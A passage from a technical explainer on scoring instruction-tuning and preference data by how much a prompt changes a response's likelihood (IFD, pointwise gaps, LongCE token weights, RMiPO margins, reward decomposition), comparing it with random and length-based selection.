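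The method measures the size of each change regardless of direction, but then averages the changes with their signs. If the prompt raises the log-probability of half the selected tokens by 2 nats and lowers that of the rest by 2, the response scores exactly 1, the same as if the prompt had no effect. Keeping high-scoring responses could therefore favour ones that the prompt partly contradicts.

The second part of the method deals with scores that are unstable under small changes in wording. In one example, an instruction asks for the average of four integers, and replacing "average" with "mean" makes the score drop sharply. To find stable pairs, the method adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of each token, recomputes the score several times, and records the mean and variance. It first selects the pairs with the highest mean scores, taking more than it needs, and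 then keeps those with the lowest variance.

Models trained on the resulting 5% selections beat those trained on the full datasets by up to 5.5 points on average across eight benchmarks. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, selecting from 52,000 examples took about 40 minutes on one GPU.

A pair can also be stable because the response has little to do with its prompt, so small changes to the prompt hardly affect the response's likelihood. Selecting for low variance may therefore favour generic responses, particularly if the first step has already selected pairs where the prompt helps little.

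### Is 1 a natural cut-off?

*Quality over Quantity*, a 2026 pipeline, uses the rule to select from about 27,000 examples of Verilog code. GPT-4o writes a test for each example, and the pipeline drops code that fails. It then trains a scoring model on 1,000 varied examples, discards pairs with an IFD of 1 or more, and sorts the rest into 100 clusters. It takes examples from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size, starting with the highest IFD. Training Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the selection raised the average share of problems it solved on the first attempt from 37.2% to 44.1%. This gain reflects the whole pipeline, including the code tests, which remove many bad responses without using likelihoods.

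In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026) scored 17.85 million translation records with a briefly trained 4-billion-parameter model. They discarded records scoring 1 or more and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million records, which they call the hardest but still learnable. These totals imply that the cut-off at 1 removed only about 2% of the records.

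In translation data, a high IFD can also mean that the reference translation is loose or belongs to another sentence. Chay-intr and colleagues are partly protected from this because they don't train directly on the selected translations. Instead, a larger model lists rules that each reference follows, writes a new translation under those rules, and checks it. A pipeline that trained directly on the references would need some other way to catch mismatches.

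The score equals 1 exactly when the gap is zero. *Quality over Quantity* describes 1 as a natural boundary that needs no tuning, but a cutoff of 1 does not necessarily separate good pairs from mismatched ones, even if every probability is exact.

In the earlier pool of two equally common prompts, one is usually answered "yes" and the other "no". Each prompt's less common answer has a probability of 0.1 after that prompt and 0.5 overall, so its perplexity ratio is 5. The cut-off would remove all of these pairs, a tenth of the dataset, even though they are all genuine. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn that each prompt always gets its usual answer.

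The best cut-off also depends on how common mismatches are. If 1% of pairs are mismatched, a pair is more likely mismatched than not only when the total gap is below −log 99, or −4.6 nats. This is a perplexity ratio of 1.02 for a 200-token response and 1.58 for a 10-token one. With accurate likelihoods, a cut-off at 1 is right for every length only if half of the pairs are mismatched, or if keeping a bad pair does more harm than losing a good one, by enough to offset the rarity of mismatches.

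Errors in the empty-prompt likelihood also move the boundary, which is why the mismatched lentil recipe passes with a score of 0.90. Even a tiny error can put memorized text on the wrong side of the cut-off, because its score is already close to 1.

Ranking by high IFD makes these errors more harmful because a pair is removed if it scores 1.01 but ranks near the top of the selection if it scores 0.99. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are mismatched, with true gaps of −0.05 nats per token, and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16 of the mismatched pairs will score just below 1. If all 16 end up in the top 500, mismatches make up 3% of the selection, three times their share of the original data.

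Shuffled pairs offer a better way to set the cut-off. The curator can count how many shuffled and original pairs each possible cut-off would remove, then choose one based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. It also helps to read a sample of the pairs just below the cut-off before prioritizing them.

### Filters, ranks and weights

A filter gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0. Errors in the score matter only if they move a pair across the cut-off, so small errors far from the cut-off do no harm. The disadvantage is that a filter can keep one pair and drop another that is almost identical.

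Weights avoid this abrupt change by multiplying each pair's loss by a number w, but they depend on the size of the score as well as its order. A common way to turn log scores into weights is to exponentiate them, and doing this with total gaps is dangerous. The effective sample size shows why:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals n when all n weights are equal, and it is close to 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. The table compares some weights for four invented responses with total gaps of 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats. The responses are 5, 20, 50 and 200 tokens long, so their per-token gaps are 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 nats.

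| Weight | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 20 | Gap of 40 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(total gap) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Total gap | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% | 2.6 |
| exp(total gap), with gaps capped at 10 | 0.2% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Rank by total gap, from 1 to 4 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 3.3 |
| exp(per-token gap) | 38% | 23% | 21% | 17% | 3.6 |
| Probability of a match | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |

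Exponentiating the total gaps gives the response at 20 nats two billionths of the weight, so training uses only one of the four examples. Exponentiating the per-token gaps gives weights from 1.2 to 2.7, which is much safer, but the order reverses and the shortest response gets the most weight. These weights are the reciprocal of the perplexity version of IFD, so they favour the pairs that IFD selection would drop first.

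Exponentiating the total gap gives the weight p(y|x)/p(y), which is legitimate in one case. If prompts and responses were paired completely at random, weighting each pair by this ratio would recover the true joint distribution on average. Most instruction data are already matched, so applying the same weights counts the match twice.

The last row of the table is closer to what a relatedness score can justify. It assumes that 1% of the pairs are mismatched and uses the probability that a pair is matched:

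w = 99 × exp(G) / [1 + 99 × exp(G)]

Here G is the total gap. All four responses get a weight of nearly 1, while a response with a gap of −10 nats gets 0.004. Once the evidence for a match is strong, a larger gap barely increases the weight. Because small errors accumulate over long responses, the curator should first test these probabilities on shuffled pairs.

If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, exponentiating them leaves an effective sample size of about exp(−s²) times the number of examples, provided the dataset is large enough. Keeping the effective sample size to at least half the number of examples requires s to be at most 0.83. If total gaps have a standard deviation of 20 nats, the curator would have to divide them by about 24 before exponentiating.

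Two details of the training code can change the effect of the weights. Dividing the weights by their mean keeps the overall size of the loss the same, so the weighting doesn't also effectively change the learning rate. If the code averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, long responses already count for more. With exponentiated per-token gaps, the 200-token response would then have 67% of the total weight instead of 17%.

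### Weighting individual tokens

A single weight for the whole response treats "Buenos" and "Aires" alike, although the prompt affects only the probability of "Buenos". Weighting tokens separately is most developed in research on long documents, where the goal is to teach models to use text from many pages earlier. That earlier text affects only a small share of tokens.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, introduced a training loss called LongCE. It gives each token the weight

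w = min[ p(token | full context) / p(token | last 4,096 tokens), 5 ]

A token that the model predicts equally well with either context gets a weight of about 1. If the distant text makes the token three times as likely, the weight is 3. The cap prevents a few tokens from dominating. The model computes the weights itself during training, so they change as it learns.

After 200 training steps on books, Llama-2-7B had 46% accuracy with LongCE and 24% with the ordinary loss on LongEval, a test of finding a given line in a long text. On RULER, a broader set of long-context tests, it scored 49.7 with LongCE and 42.7 with the ordinary loss. The difference was smaller on the more realistic tasks in LongBench, where the scores were 28.2 and 26.9. Calculating the second likelihood added about 80% to the computation, though other settings reduced this to 36% with almost no loss in performance. *RWKV-X*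 (2025) used LongCE to train a more efficient type of model on texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

Fang and colleagues also found that the ratio alone can pick out the wrong tokens. On LongEval, where they knew which tokens contained the answer, a threshold on the ratio classified 85.6% of tokens correctly. Requiring the token to be reasonably likely with the full context as well raised accuracy to 98.2%, because it excluded tokens that gain a lot from the context but remain hard to predict. The requirement is similar to the plausibility cut-off in contrastive decoding.

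In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) generalized the approach to other ways of comparing predictions from long and short contexts. They report that the model supplying the short-context predictions can be much smaller than the one being trained. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) adds a threshold to LongCE. Only tokens that gain more than 1 nat and have at least 128 tokens of short context get extra weight. All others get a weight of 1, and the method then rescales the weights to a mean of 1.

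One could do the same with instruction data by comparing each token's probability with and without the prompt. In "It's Buenos Aires", the ratios are 20, 9,000 and 1, so the capped weights would be 5, 5 and 1. The studies of long documents didn't test this on instruction data. Instruction data pose an extra risk because words copied from the prompt would often reach the cap, so a response that merely repeated the question would get some of the highest weights in the dataset.

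Changing the weights can itself affect training, so anyone who tries it needs to check that the score is responsible for any improvement. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) includes such a control for a method that gives more weight to tokens with a long stretch of the same document before them. Random weights with the same total lowered all four average scores by 0.2 to 0.7 points, while a simple version of the real weights raised them by 1.3 to 5.1 points. For prompt-based weights, the equivalent control is to shuffle the weights among the response tokens and train again.

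## Whether selection by the ratio beats random and simpler selection

In the original IFD experiments, a model trained on a small IFD-selected subset of Alpaca often beat one trained on all of it, while models trained on random subsets did not. Later studies repeated the comparison on larger and more varied datasets. In most of these studies, IFD selection did no better than random, and in some it did much worse.

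### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest test is to train one model on the selected examples and another on the same number of random examples. Matching the number of response tokens is fairer. If 5,000 selected responses average 400 tokens and random ones average 100, the second model needs 20,000 examples to match. The studies below match only the number of examples, which favours IFD if its selections have longer responses than average.

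The random baseline also needs several draws. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew 10,000 random examples from one dataset five times and trained Llama 3 8B on each draw. The average benchmark score ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, ranged from 42.1% to 49.0%. A study that used only one of these draws as its baseline could easily overstate or understate a method's advantage over random selection by a point or more.

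When a dataset mixes several sources, a random baseline can reasonably either sample all examples with equal probability or take equal numbers from each source where possible. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. With 326,000 examples, the first had an average score of 44.5 and the second 47.5, so a method could beat one random baseline and lose to the other.

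The selected and random examples must also come from the same pool. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), smaller datasets at first seemed to work better, but each came from a different version of the data. The researchers then compared 15,607 examples selected for well-structured reasoning with 15,607 random ones from the same pool. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, respectively, although the researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. That selection didn't use likelihoods, but comparing examples from different pools could also distort a test of IFD.

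Two further controls deal with length. Training on the longest responses shows whether selecting by a score works better than selecting by length. If a language model judges the answers, the study should also correct for the judge's preference for long ones, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does with its length-controlled win rate.

### Gains over the full dataset

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* contains some of the best recent results for IFD. The researchers used a small model to compute IFD, kept 10% of each dataset, and compared models trained on that selection with models trained on the full dataset. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score with the full data, then with the IFD selection.

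| | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning score in pairwise judging | 1.000 → 1.198 | 1.000 → 1.186 | 1.000 → 1.248 | 1.000 → 1.294 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 5.65 → 7.58 | 6.02 → 6.34 | Unclear | 4.60 → 5.84 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 13.19 → 14.85 | 14.75 → 12.82 | Unclear | 10.77 → 9.91 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.81 → 63.37 | 61.32 → 63.65 | 51.40 → 55.50 | 51.15 → 55.99 |
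| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.46 → 53.42 | 55.42 → 50.64 | 18.73 → 26.80 | 32.37 → 28.89 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 40.90 → 35.52 | 42.20 → 40.67 | 31.18 → 33.68 | 31.84 → 36.55 |

(The paper gives the same two AlpacaEval figures for Mistral trained on all of Alpaca-GPT-4 as for Llama, which is probably a copying error.)

GPT-4.1-mini judged each pair of answers in both orders, but the winning score, defined as in *Superfiltering*, does not correct for length. AlpacaEval allows a rough check of the effect of length. Its ordinary win rate rose in all three settings with usable figures, but its length-controlled win rate rose in one and fell in two. Longer answers therefore probably explain some of the gain in pairwise judging.

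Models trained on the full dataset also did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Models trained on the IFD selections scored 2 to 7 points lower in all four settings. The researchers conclude that the ability to follow such instructions depends more on the amount of data than on its quality.

The paper's main experiments have no random baseline. All five selection methods beat training on the full data in pairwise judging in every setting. Each model made three passes over its data, so those trained on 10% also took about a tenth as many training steps. Without a model trained on a random 10%, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from choosing good examples and how much from training less.

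The results for the paper's own method are another reason to doubt that the choice of examples matters much. The method favours pairs with a strong influence as worked examples, and few of these are among the pairs with the highest IFD. With Llama, the winning scores on Alpaca-GPT-4 were 1.215 for the paper's method and 1.198 for IFD. On WizardLM they were 1.169 for the paper's method and 1.186 for IFD. The final method also weights the influence and removes similar examples, so its selections may overlap somewhat more with those of IFD, but two largely different selections still seem to have produced almost equally good models.

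In a separate experiment on medical questions, the paper compares its own method, but not IFD, with random selection. A 30% selection by its method beat a random 30% on all three tests with both models, in one case by 46.0 to 29.5, so some forms of selection can clearly beat random sampling.

### Comparisons with random selection

Three studies report average benchmark scores for both IFD and random selection. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 10% of a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions, and averaged three runs. Xia and colleagues selected from OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and from 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT in WildChat. Ivison and colleagues used the unfiltered data behind Tulu 2, an open instruction-tuned model.

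| Examples selected | Model trained | IFD | Random | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a 97,500-example mixture | Qwen2-7B | 55.4 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| 10% of a 97,500-example mixture | Llama 2 7B | 30.0 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| 10,000 from OpenHermes 2.5 | Qwen2-7B | 55.1 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 59.7 |
| 10,000 from OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama 3 8B | 48.7 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 57.2 |
| 10,000 from WildChat | Qwen2-7B | 57.4 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 61.7 |
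| 10,000 from WildChat | Llama 3 8B | 53.1 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 54.6 |
| 10,000 from 200,000 Tulu 2 examples | Llama 2 7B | 38.7 | 40.9 or 42.2 | Not reported |
| 10,000 from 5.8 million Tulu 2 examples | Llama 2 7B | 35.8 | 40.7 or 41.1 | 50.8 |
| 326,000 from 5.8 million Tulu 2 examples | Llama 2 7B | 35.7 | 44.5 or 47.5 | 50.8 |

For OpenHermes and WildChat, the table gives the range over five random draws. For Tulu 2, the two random figures are for ordinary sampling and for sampling balanced across sources. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different benchmarks.

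IFD never clearly beat random selection in these experiments. The methods tied in the first two rows. In three of the four OpenHermes and WildChat settings, IFD did worse than all five random draws. If IFD were equivalent to another random draw, it would come last of six about one time in six, and would do so in at least three of four independent settings only about 2% of the time. So IFD seems to have been worse than random on these datasets.

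Xia and colleagues also found no method significantly better than random selection in a significance test. This adds little, because the test combines scores from very different benchmarks. With Qwen2, for example, typical scores were about 35% on IFEval and 80% on GSM8K, and a gap that large would make a difference of a point or two between methods hard to detect.

The results for individual benchmarks are less consistent than the averages. After training on the OpenHermes selection, Qwen2 scored 68.5% on HumanEval, higher than with any random draw, but only 56.7% on MMLU, compared with about 68% for the random draws. Llama 3 scored lower on HumanEval after IFD selection (32.4%) than after random selection (at least 42.1%).

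IFD did somewhat better with larger selections from WildChat. Selecting 50,000 examples by taking those with the highest IFD scores within groups of similar examples gave Qwen2 a score of 60.4, just above the best of five random draws at 60.3, but gave Llama 3 a score of 52.3, below all of its random draws. Grouping also had mixed effects with 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, raising Llama 3's score from 48.7 to 51.1 but lowering Qwen2's from 55.1 to 54.6.

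IFD selection did worse with a larger pool in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. The average score fell from 38.7 when they chose 10,000 examples from 200,000 (the top 5%) to 35.8 when they chose 10,000 from 5.8 million (the top 0.17%). Extreme scores are more likely to come from estimation errors or unusual data, which may explain the decline.

Most of the gap in the last row of the table comes from one benchmark. On SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, the IFD model scored 17.0, compared with 81.5 and 87.9 for the random baselines. On the first version of AlpacaEval, which did not control for length, it scored 57.4, compared with 33.9 and 43.2. Without SQuAD, the IFD model averages 38.9, between the two random baselines at 38.3 and 40.8. Without AlpacaEval as well, it averages 35.2, below the baselines at 39.1 and 40.3.

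A tendency to give long, conversational answers could explain both extremes. IFD selected an unusually large share of ShareGPT, which consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and training on these may produce such answers. The AlpacaEval judge tends to rate them highly. SQuAD scores answers by how closely their words match a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score even when the answer is right. The researchers noticed this problem in pilot experiments and added examples to the prompt to prevent it, but these may not have been enough for the IFD model.

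Selecting by a single likelihood also gave mixed results. When Ivison and colleagues selected the 326,000 examples with the highest loss, the average was 36.6, and examples from the middle of the loss distribution gave 41.3, both below the random baselines. In Xia and colleagues' study with Qwen2, selecting 10,000 high-loss examples from WildChat gave 60.4, above all five random draws, but the same method gave 54.0 on OpenHermes, well below the random draws.

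Other methods did beat random selection on the same data. Chang and colleagues' method chooses examples whose training updates provide new information without opposing those from examples already chosen. It scored 58.0 with Qwen2 and 31.1 with Llama 2. Ivison and colleagues' best method, RDS+, chooses examples whose internal representations resemble those of a small set of target examples. With 326,000 examples it scored 50.9, slightly above the 49.5 for the human-curated Tulu 2 mixture. RDS+ had an advantage over IFD because its target examples came from the same tasks as the tests, but it still scored 50.4 when the targets came from Arena-Hard, a separate set of difficult user requests.

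### How much the result depends on the setting

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested the original IFD procedure on four datasets, selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples to train LLaMA-7B. It compared the results with several random baselines and a longest-response baseline, using length-controlled judging. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA, which combines scores from a trained quality model with a check for similar examples, beat random selection consistently.

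On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000. Any two selections of 10,000 must share at least 5,000 examples, so the methods' training sets were fairly similar at that size. The AlpacaEval results also come from only 300 prompts. Some of the reversal could therefore be noise, but that much noise would also make the good result at 5,000 unreliable.

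The results also depended on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU but competitive on an average of seven tasks that included MMLU. With the larger selections, methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval, although both are meant to measure instruction following. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every selection method.

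Diddee and Ippolito built a second random baseline from examples that no method had chosen. It did worse than everything else in most tests, so the chosen examples seem to be better than the ones left over. But this baseline excludes the choices of all the methods at once, so it doesn't show that IFD's choices in particular were good.

Scoring can also cost more than it saves. On the same rented GPUs, scoring Alpaca with the original IFD procedure would take 855 minutes and cost about $111, while training on the whole dataset would take 120 minutes and cost about $16. Across the four datasets, scoring cost between two and seven times as much as training on everything. A small scoring model such as GPT-2 removes most of this cost, but random selection needs no scoring.

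### The longest responses

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of three other models, which were trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 rated highest, and on LIMA, 1,000 examples that people had carefully chosen or written. The model won 46.3% of comparisons against the LIMA model and lost 28.3%.

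GPT-4 may prefer long answers, so the researchers tested whether length explained the results. They forced the models trained on full Alpaca and on the highest-rated examples to write at least 150 tokens, and the judges still preferred the longest-response model. They also collected 425 judgments from people told to ignore length, and the longest-response model won 71.0% of these against the model trained on full Alpaca. Length alone can't explain its win over the LIMA model, which wrote answers of similar length.

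The gains were much smaller on some other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate was 3.16% after training on the longest responses and 2.74% after training on all of Alpaca. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, training on the longest responses raised the score from 3.74 to 3.96 for Llama 2 7B but lowered it from 5.40 to 5.32 for Llama 2 13B.

Results from Xia and colleagues allow a direct comparison between length and IFD. For the length method, they grouped similar examples and selected from each group by token count, taking more from larger groups in proportion to their size. The table shows the average scores with 10,000 examples.

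| Dataset and model | IFD | Token length | Best of five random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5, Qwen2-7B | 55.1 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama 3 8B | 48.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 57.4 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 53.1 | 55.5 | 54.4 |

Selecting by token length beat selecting by IFD in all four settings. It also beat all the random draws for Llama 3, but not for Qwen2. The researchers suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long examples. Longer examples also contain more training tokens, so a random selection with the same number of tokens might have done as well.

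If IFD were only an indirect measure of response length, the two methods should have done about equally well. One possible difference is in the prompts, since the instructions that IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. This fits the earlier point that a short prompt limits the gap, which tends to keep the IFD high. Favoring short instructions may leave out detailed requests and questions about long passages, and selecting by token length doesn't have this preference.

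The difference between IFD selection and longest-response selection almost disappears in Diddee and Ippolito's MMLU results. With 1,000 examples, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.7 percentage points of each other on all four datasets. MMLU may be a poor test for comparing the methods, since LLaMA-7B scored close to 35% whatever the training data.

### Gradients from high- and low-IFD data

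Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, studied how high- and low-IFD examples would change a model, but did not compare trained models. They took the 200 highest- and 200 lowest-scoring examples in WizardLM and computed their gradients in the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B. These gradients give the direction and size of a training update.

They measured each gradient's overall size with the nuclear norm and its variety with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the update. In the attention layers' output matrices, high-IFD examples had an average norm of 2.7 and an effective rank of 165.2, compared with 8.3 and 12.5 for low-IFD examples. The researchers interpret this as a sign that high-IFD data are better, because they require smaller changes to the model but in more directions. Three other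 measures of quality gave the same pattern.

Length could produce much of this pattern. A single example's gradient for one of these matrices sums one term per token, and each term adds at most one to the rank. The gradient from a 30-token example therefore can't have a rank above 30, however good the example is. The loss is also averaged over response tokens, so in a long response the tokens' contributions partly cancel and the gradient tends to be smaller. If the other quality measures also favour longer examples, they would show the same pattern for the same reason.

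The labels are also questionable, because the paper says a high IFD suggests an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction but treats the examples with the highest IFD as the high-quality group. Repeating the measurement with high- and low-IFD examples of equal length would show how much of the difference remains.

### Training on responses without prompts

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that response tuning, which trains a model on responses alone, also produces a model that follows instructions. This result gives reason to doubt an assumption behind selecting by the ratio, that the relation between a prompt and its response affects what a model learns from the pair.

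The paper distinguishes two things that instruction tuning might teach a model: to treat the prompt as a request, and what a desirable response looks like. A model that treats "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as a request writes the recipe instead of continuing with "Give me a recipe for cake". Response tuning can directly teach only what a desirable response looks like, because the model never sees which request a response answers. If the model still follows instructions afterwards, it must have learned much of the connection between requests and answers before response tuning.

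This may help explain why the gap predicts training value so poorly. Among pairs that already match, training on a response that depends strongly on its prompt may help little more than training on one that depends on it weakly. The quality, style and variety of the responses could matter more. Ivison and colleagues found something similar when they varied which part of each example RDS+ used. Selecting by the response alone gave an average score of 45.1, by the prompt alone 43.2, and by both 46.4.

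Mismatched pairs can still be harmful. Training on a lentil recipe with no prompt teaches the model how recipes look, but training on it as the answer to "17 is a prime number, isn't it?" also teaches the model to ignore the question. A curator can therefore use the ratio to remove likely mismatches without assuming that it identifies the best of the remaining pairs.

A simple experiment could test whether the prompt matters to a selection's success. It would train two models with prompts, one on the selected examples and one on random examples, and then train another two on the same responses without prompts. If the selected examples had the same advantage in both cases, selection would work because the responses are useful on their own, not because they depend on their prompts.

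## Preference pairs and reward models

A curator can compute the total gap for each response in a preference pair and subtract one from the other. The difference shows which response depends more on the prompt, but people often prefer a response for other reasons.

### The difference between two gaps

For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the difference is

ΔG = [log p(y_c|x) − log p(y_r|x)] − [log p(y_c) − log p(y_r)]

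The first bracket is the difference in conditional log-likelihood, and the second is the difference in marginal log-likelihood. If all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, PMI is symmetric and log p(x) cancels, so ΔG equals log p(x|y_c) − log p(x|y_r). A positive ΔG then means that the prompt is more probable given the chosen response than given the rejected one.

The table gives some invented pairs, with gaps in nats.

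| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen gap | Rejected gap | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is malaria? | A paragraph on the disease | "I don't know" | 45 | 0.5 | 44.5 |
| Which planet has the shortest year? | A sentence naming Mercury | The same sentence naming Venus | 22.9 | 20 | 2.9 |
| What is the capital of Argentina? | "It's Buenos Aires" | Three paragraphs on the city's history | 12.1 | 25 | −12.9 |
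| How can I get someone else's social security number? | "I can't help with that" | Step-by-step instructions | 4.6 | 60 | −55.4 |

Weighting pairs by ΔG would favour the malaria pair and others in which the rejected response is generic or off topic. A reward model learns such pairs easily. The planet pair would get little weight, although it is the only one in which the preference depends on a fact. The safety pair would get the least, because the harmful answer follows the prompt much more closely than the refusal does. Total gaps also tend to grow with length, so the weights would favour pairs with a longer chosen response.

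Two on-topic responses may hardly differ on this score. Most of each gap comes from words that any answer to the prompt would use, so subtracting one gap from the other leaves a difference that is small compared with the errors. If each gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 nats, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 8.5 nats, and the difference for the planet pair would have the wrong sign about 37% of the time.

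The approximation used for the marginal likelihood matters here too. An error that is the same for every response cancels when the two scores are subtracted, but one that depends on style does not. If the marginal is averaged over K prompts that include the true one, two long, relevant responses will both reach the log K ceiling, making ΔG zero whatever the real difference.

### Giving less weight to pairs that differ more

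Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, use ΔG in the opposite way, to reduce the influence of pairs with a large difference. Their method, RMiPO, trains a language model directly on preference pairs with the loss

−log σ(ΔR − γ)

Here ΔR is the difference between the responses' average log-likelihoods per token, multiplied by a constant, and γ is a margin that the chosen response has to win by. A pair's weight in the gradient is σ(γ − ΔR), so a larger margin keeps the pair influential for longer. With ΔR at 1, for example, the weight is 0.38 for a margin of 0.5 and 0.62 for a margin of 1.5. RMiPO sets the margin separately for each pair:

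γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) × exp(−max(0, ΔG))

A pair gets a margin near the minimum when its chosen response is much more specific to the prompt than the rejected one, on the grounds that the model can already separate the two. A pair with a zero or negative ΔG gets the maximum margin. This keeps safety pairs like the one in the table, which a weight proportional to ΔG would discard.

The exponential falls quickly enough that a difference of 3 nats brings the margin 95% of the way to its minimum. If ΔG is a difference of total gaps, as in the formula, most pairs of long responses will have a margin near one end of its range, and the margin will depend mainly on the sign of ΔG.

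Liao and colleagues trained four Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. RMiPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7 to 11 points above DPO's. Compared with the best of ten competing methods in each setting, RMiPO scored between 0.8 points lower and 0.6 points higher, although those methods had the benefit of tuning. In a separate test, adding mutual information to a version that already had the adjustable margin and the exponential raised all six benchmark scores, by 0.35 to 1.94 points. The mutual information score therefore seems to help a little, but most of the advantage over DPO must come from elsewhere, since other methods get similar results without it.

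### Reward models that hardly use the prompt

A reward model should judge a response as an answer to its prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, does this on two of its training datasets. For each pair, they computed the reward gap, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They then replaced the prompt with other prompts from the dataset and recomputed the gap. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

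The usual training loss lets a reward model learn which response is preferred without using the prompt, because nearly every pair of responses occurs only once in a preference dataset. Some of this insensitivity to the prompt may be legitimate, since a rude or garbled response is worse than a clear one after almost any prompt. But a model that relies on the responses alone will go wrong when a new prompt should reverse the preference.

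Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free part, r₂, depends only on the response, and the prompt-related part, r₁, is whatever is left. The reward gap for a pair splits in the same way, into Δr₁ and Δr₂. To find Δr₂, they require that the prompt-related part favour neither response on average:

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = 1/2

Suppose the reward gap for a pair is 3 after its own prompt, and 2 and 1 after two other prompts, with all three prompts counting equally. The average on the left side falls as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search can find Δr₂ without a second reward model. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the search covers the range from −10 to 10 and starts at the midpoint, 0. There the average is 0.85, which is too high, so Δr₂ must be above 0. At the next midpoint, 5, the average is 0.06, which is too low, so Δr₂ must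 be below 5. The search converges to 2. So 2 of the original reward gap of 3 is prompt-free, and the remaining 1 comes from the prompt.

Averaging the rewards directly would be simpler but less reliable. In the paper's counterexample, the first response has a reward of a million after 0.1% of prompts and 0 after the rest, while the second has a reward of 0 after that 0.1% and 1 after the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second about 1, although the second is better after 99.9% of prompts. The logistic function limits how much any one prompt can contribute, so the search gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, in favour of the second response.

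### Where the conditional likelihood comes in

The prompts in the average should not all count equally. A prompt that could plausibly have produced both responses says more about them than an unrelated one. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a prompt is

p(x|y₁, y₂) = p(x) p(y₁, y₂|x) / p(y₁, y₂)

The method samples prompts from the dataset and reweights them by p(y₁, y₂|x). If a model generated the two responses independently, this is the product of their conditional likelihoods, p(y₁|x) p(y₂|x), and the denominator is the same for every prompt. The likelihoods don't depend on the reward model, so they need to be calculated only once for the whole training run.

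When responses are long, these weights may give the other prompts almost no influence. If each response in the pair is 40 nats less likely after an unrelated prompt, that prompt gets e⁻⁸⁰ times the weight of the true one. The true prompt then effectively determines the average, so the search classifies the entire reward gap as prompt-free. Responses that suit several prompts in the sample avoid this problem, but most full-length responses don't.

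For responses of unknown origin, Mao and colleagues replace the likelihoods with fixed weights. The pair's own prompt gets a weight p, and the other K − 1 sampled prompts share the rest equally. In the example above, giving the pair's own prompt half the weight changes the prompt-free gap from 2 to 2.3, and giving it all the weight changes the gap to 3. Mao and colleagues call this last case pessimistic, since a preference seen with only one prompt counts as prompt-free until data from other prompts contradicts that. Their main experiments train on existing datasets, including SHP, which contains responses people wrote on Reddit, so their results probably support the split with fixed weights more than the likelihood weighting.

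### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

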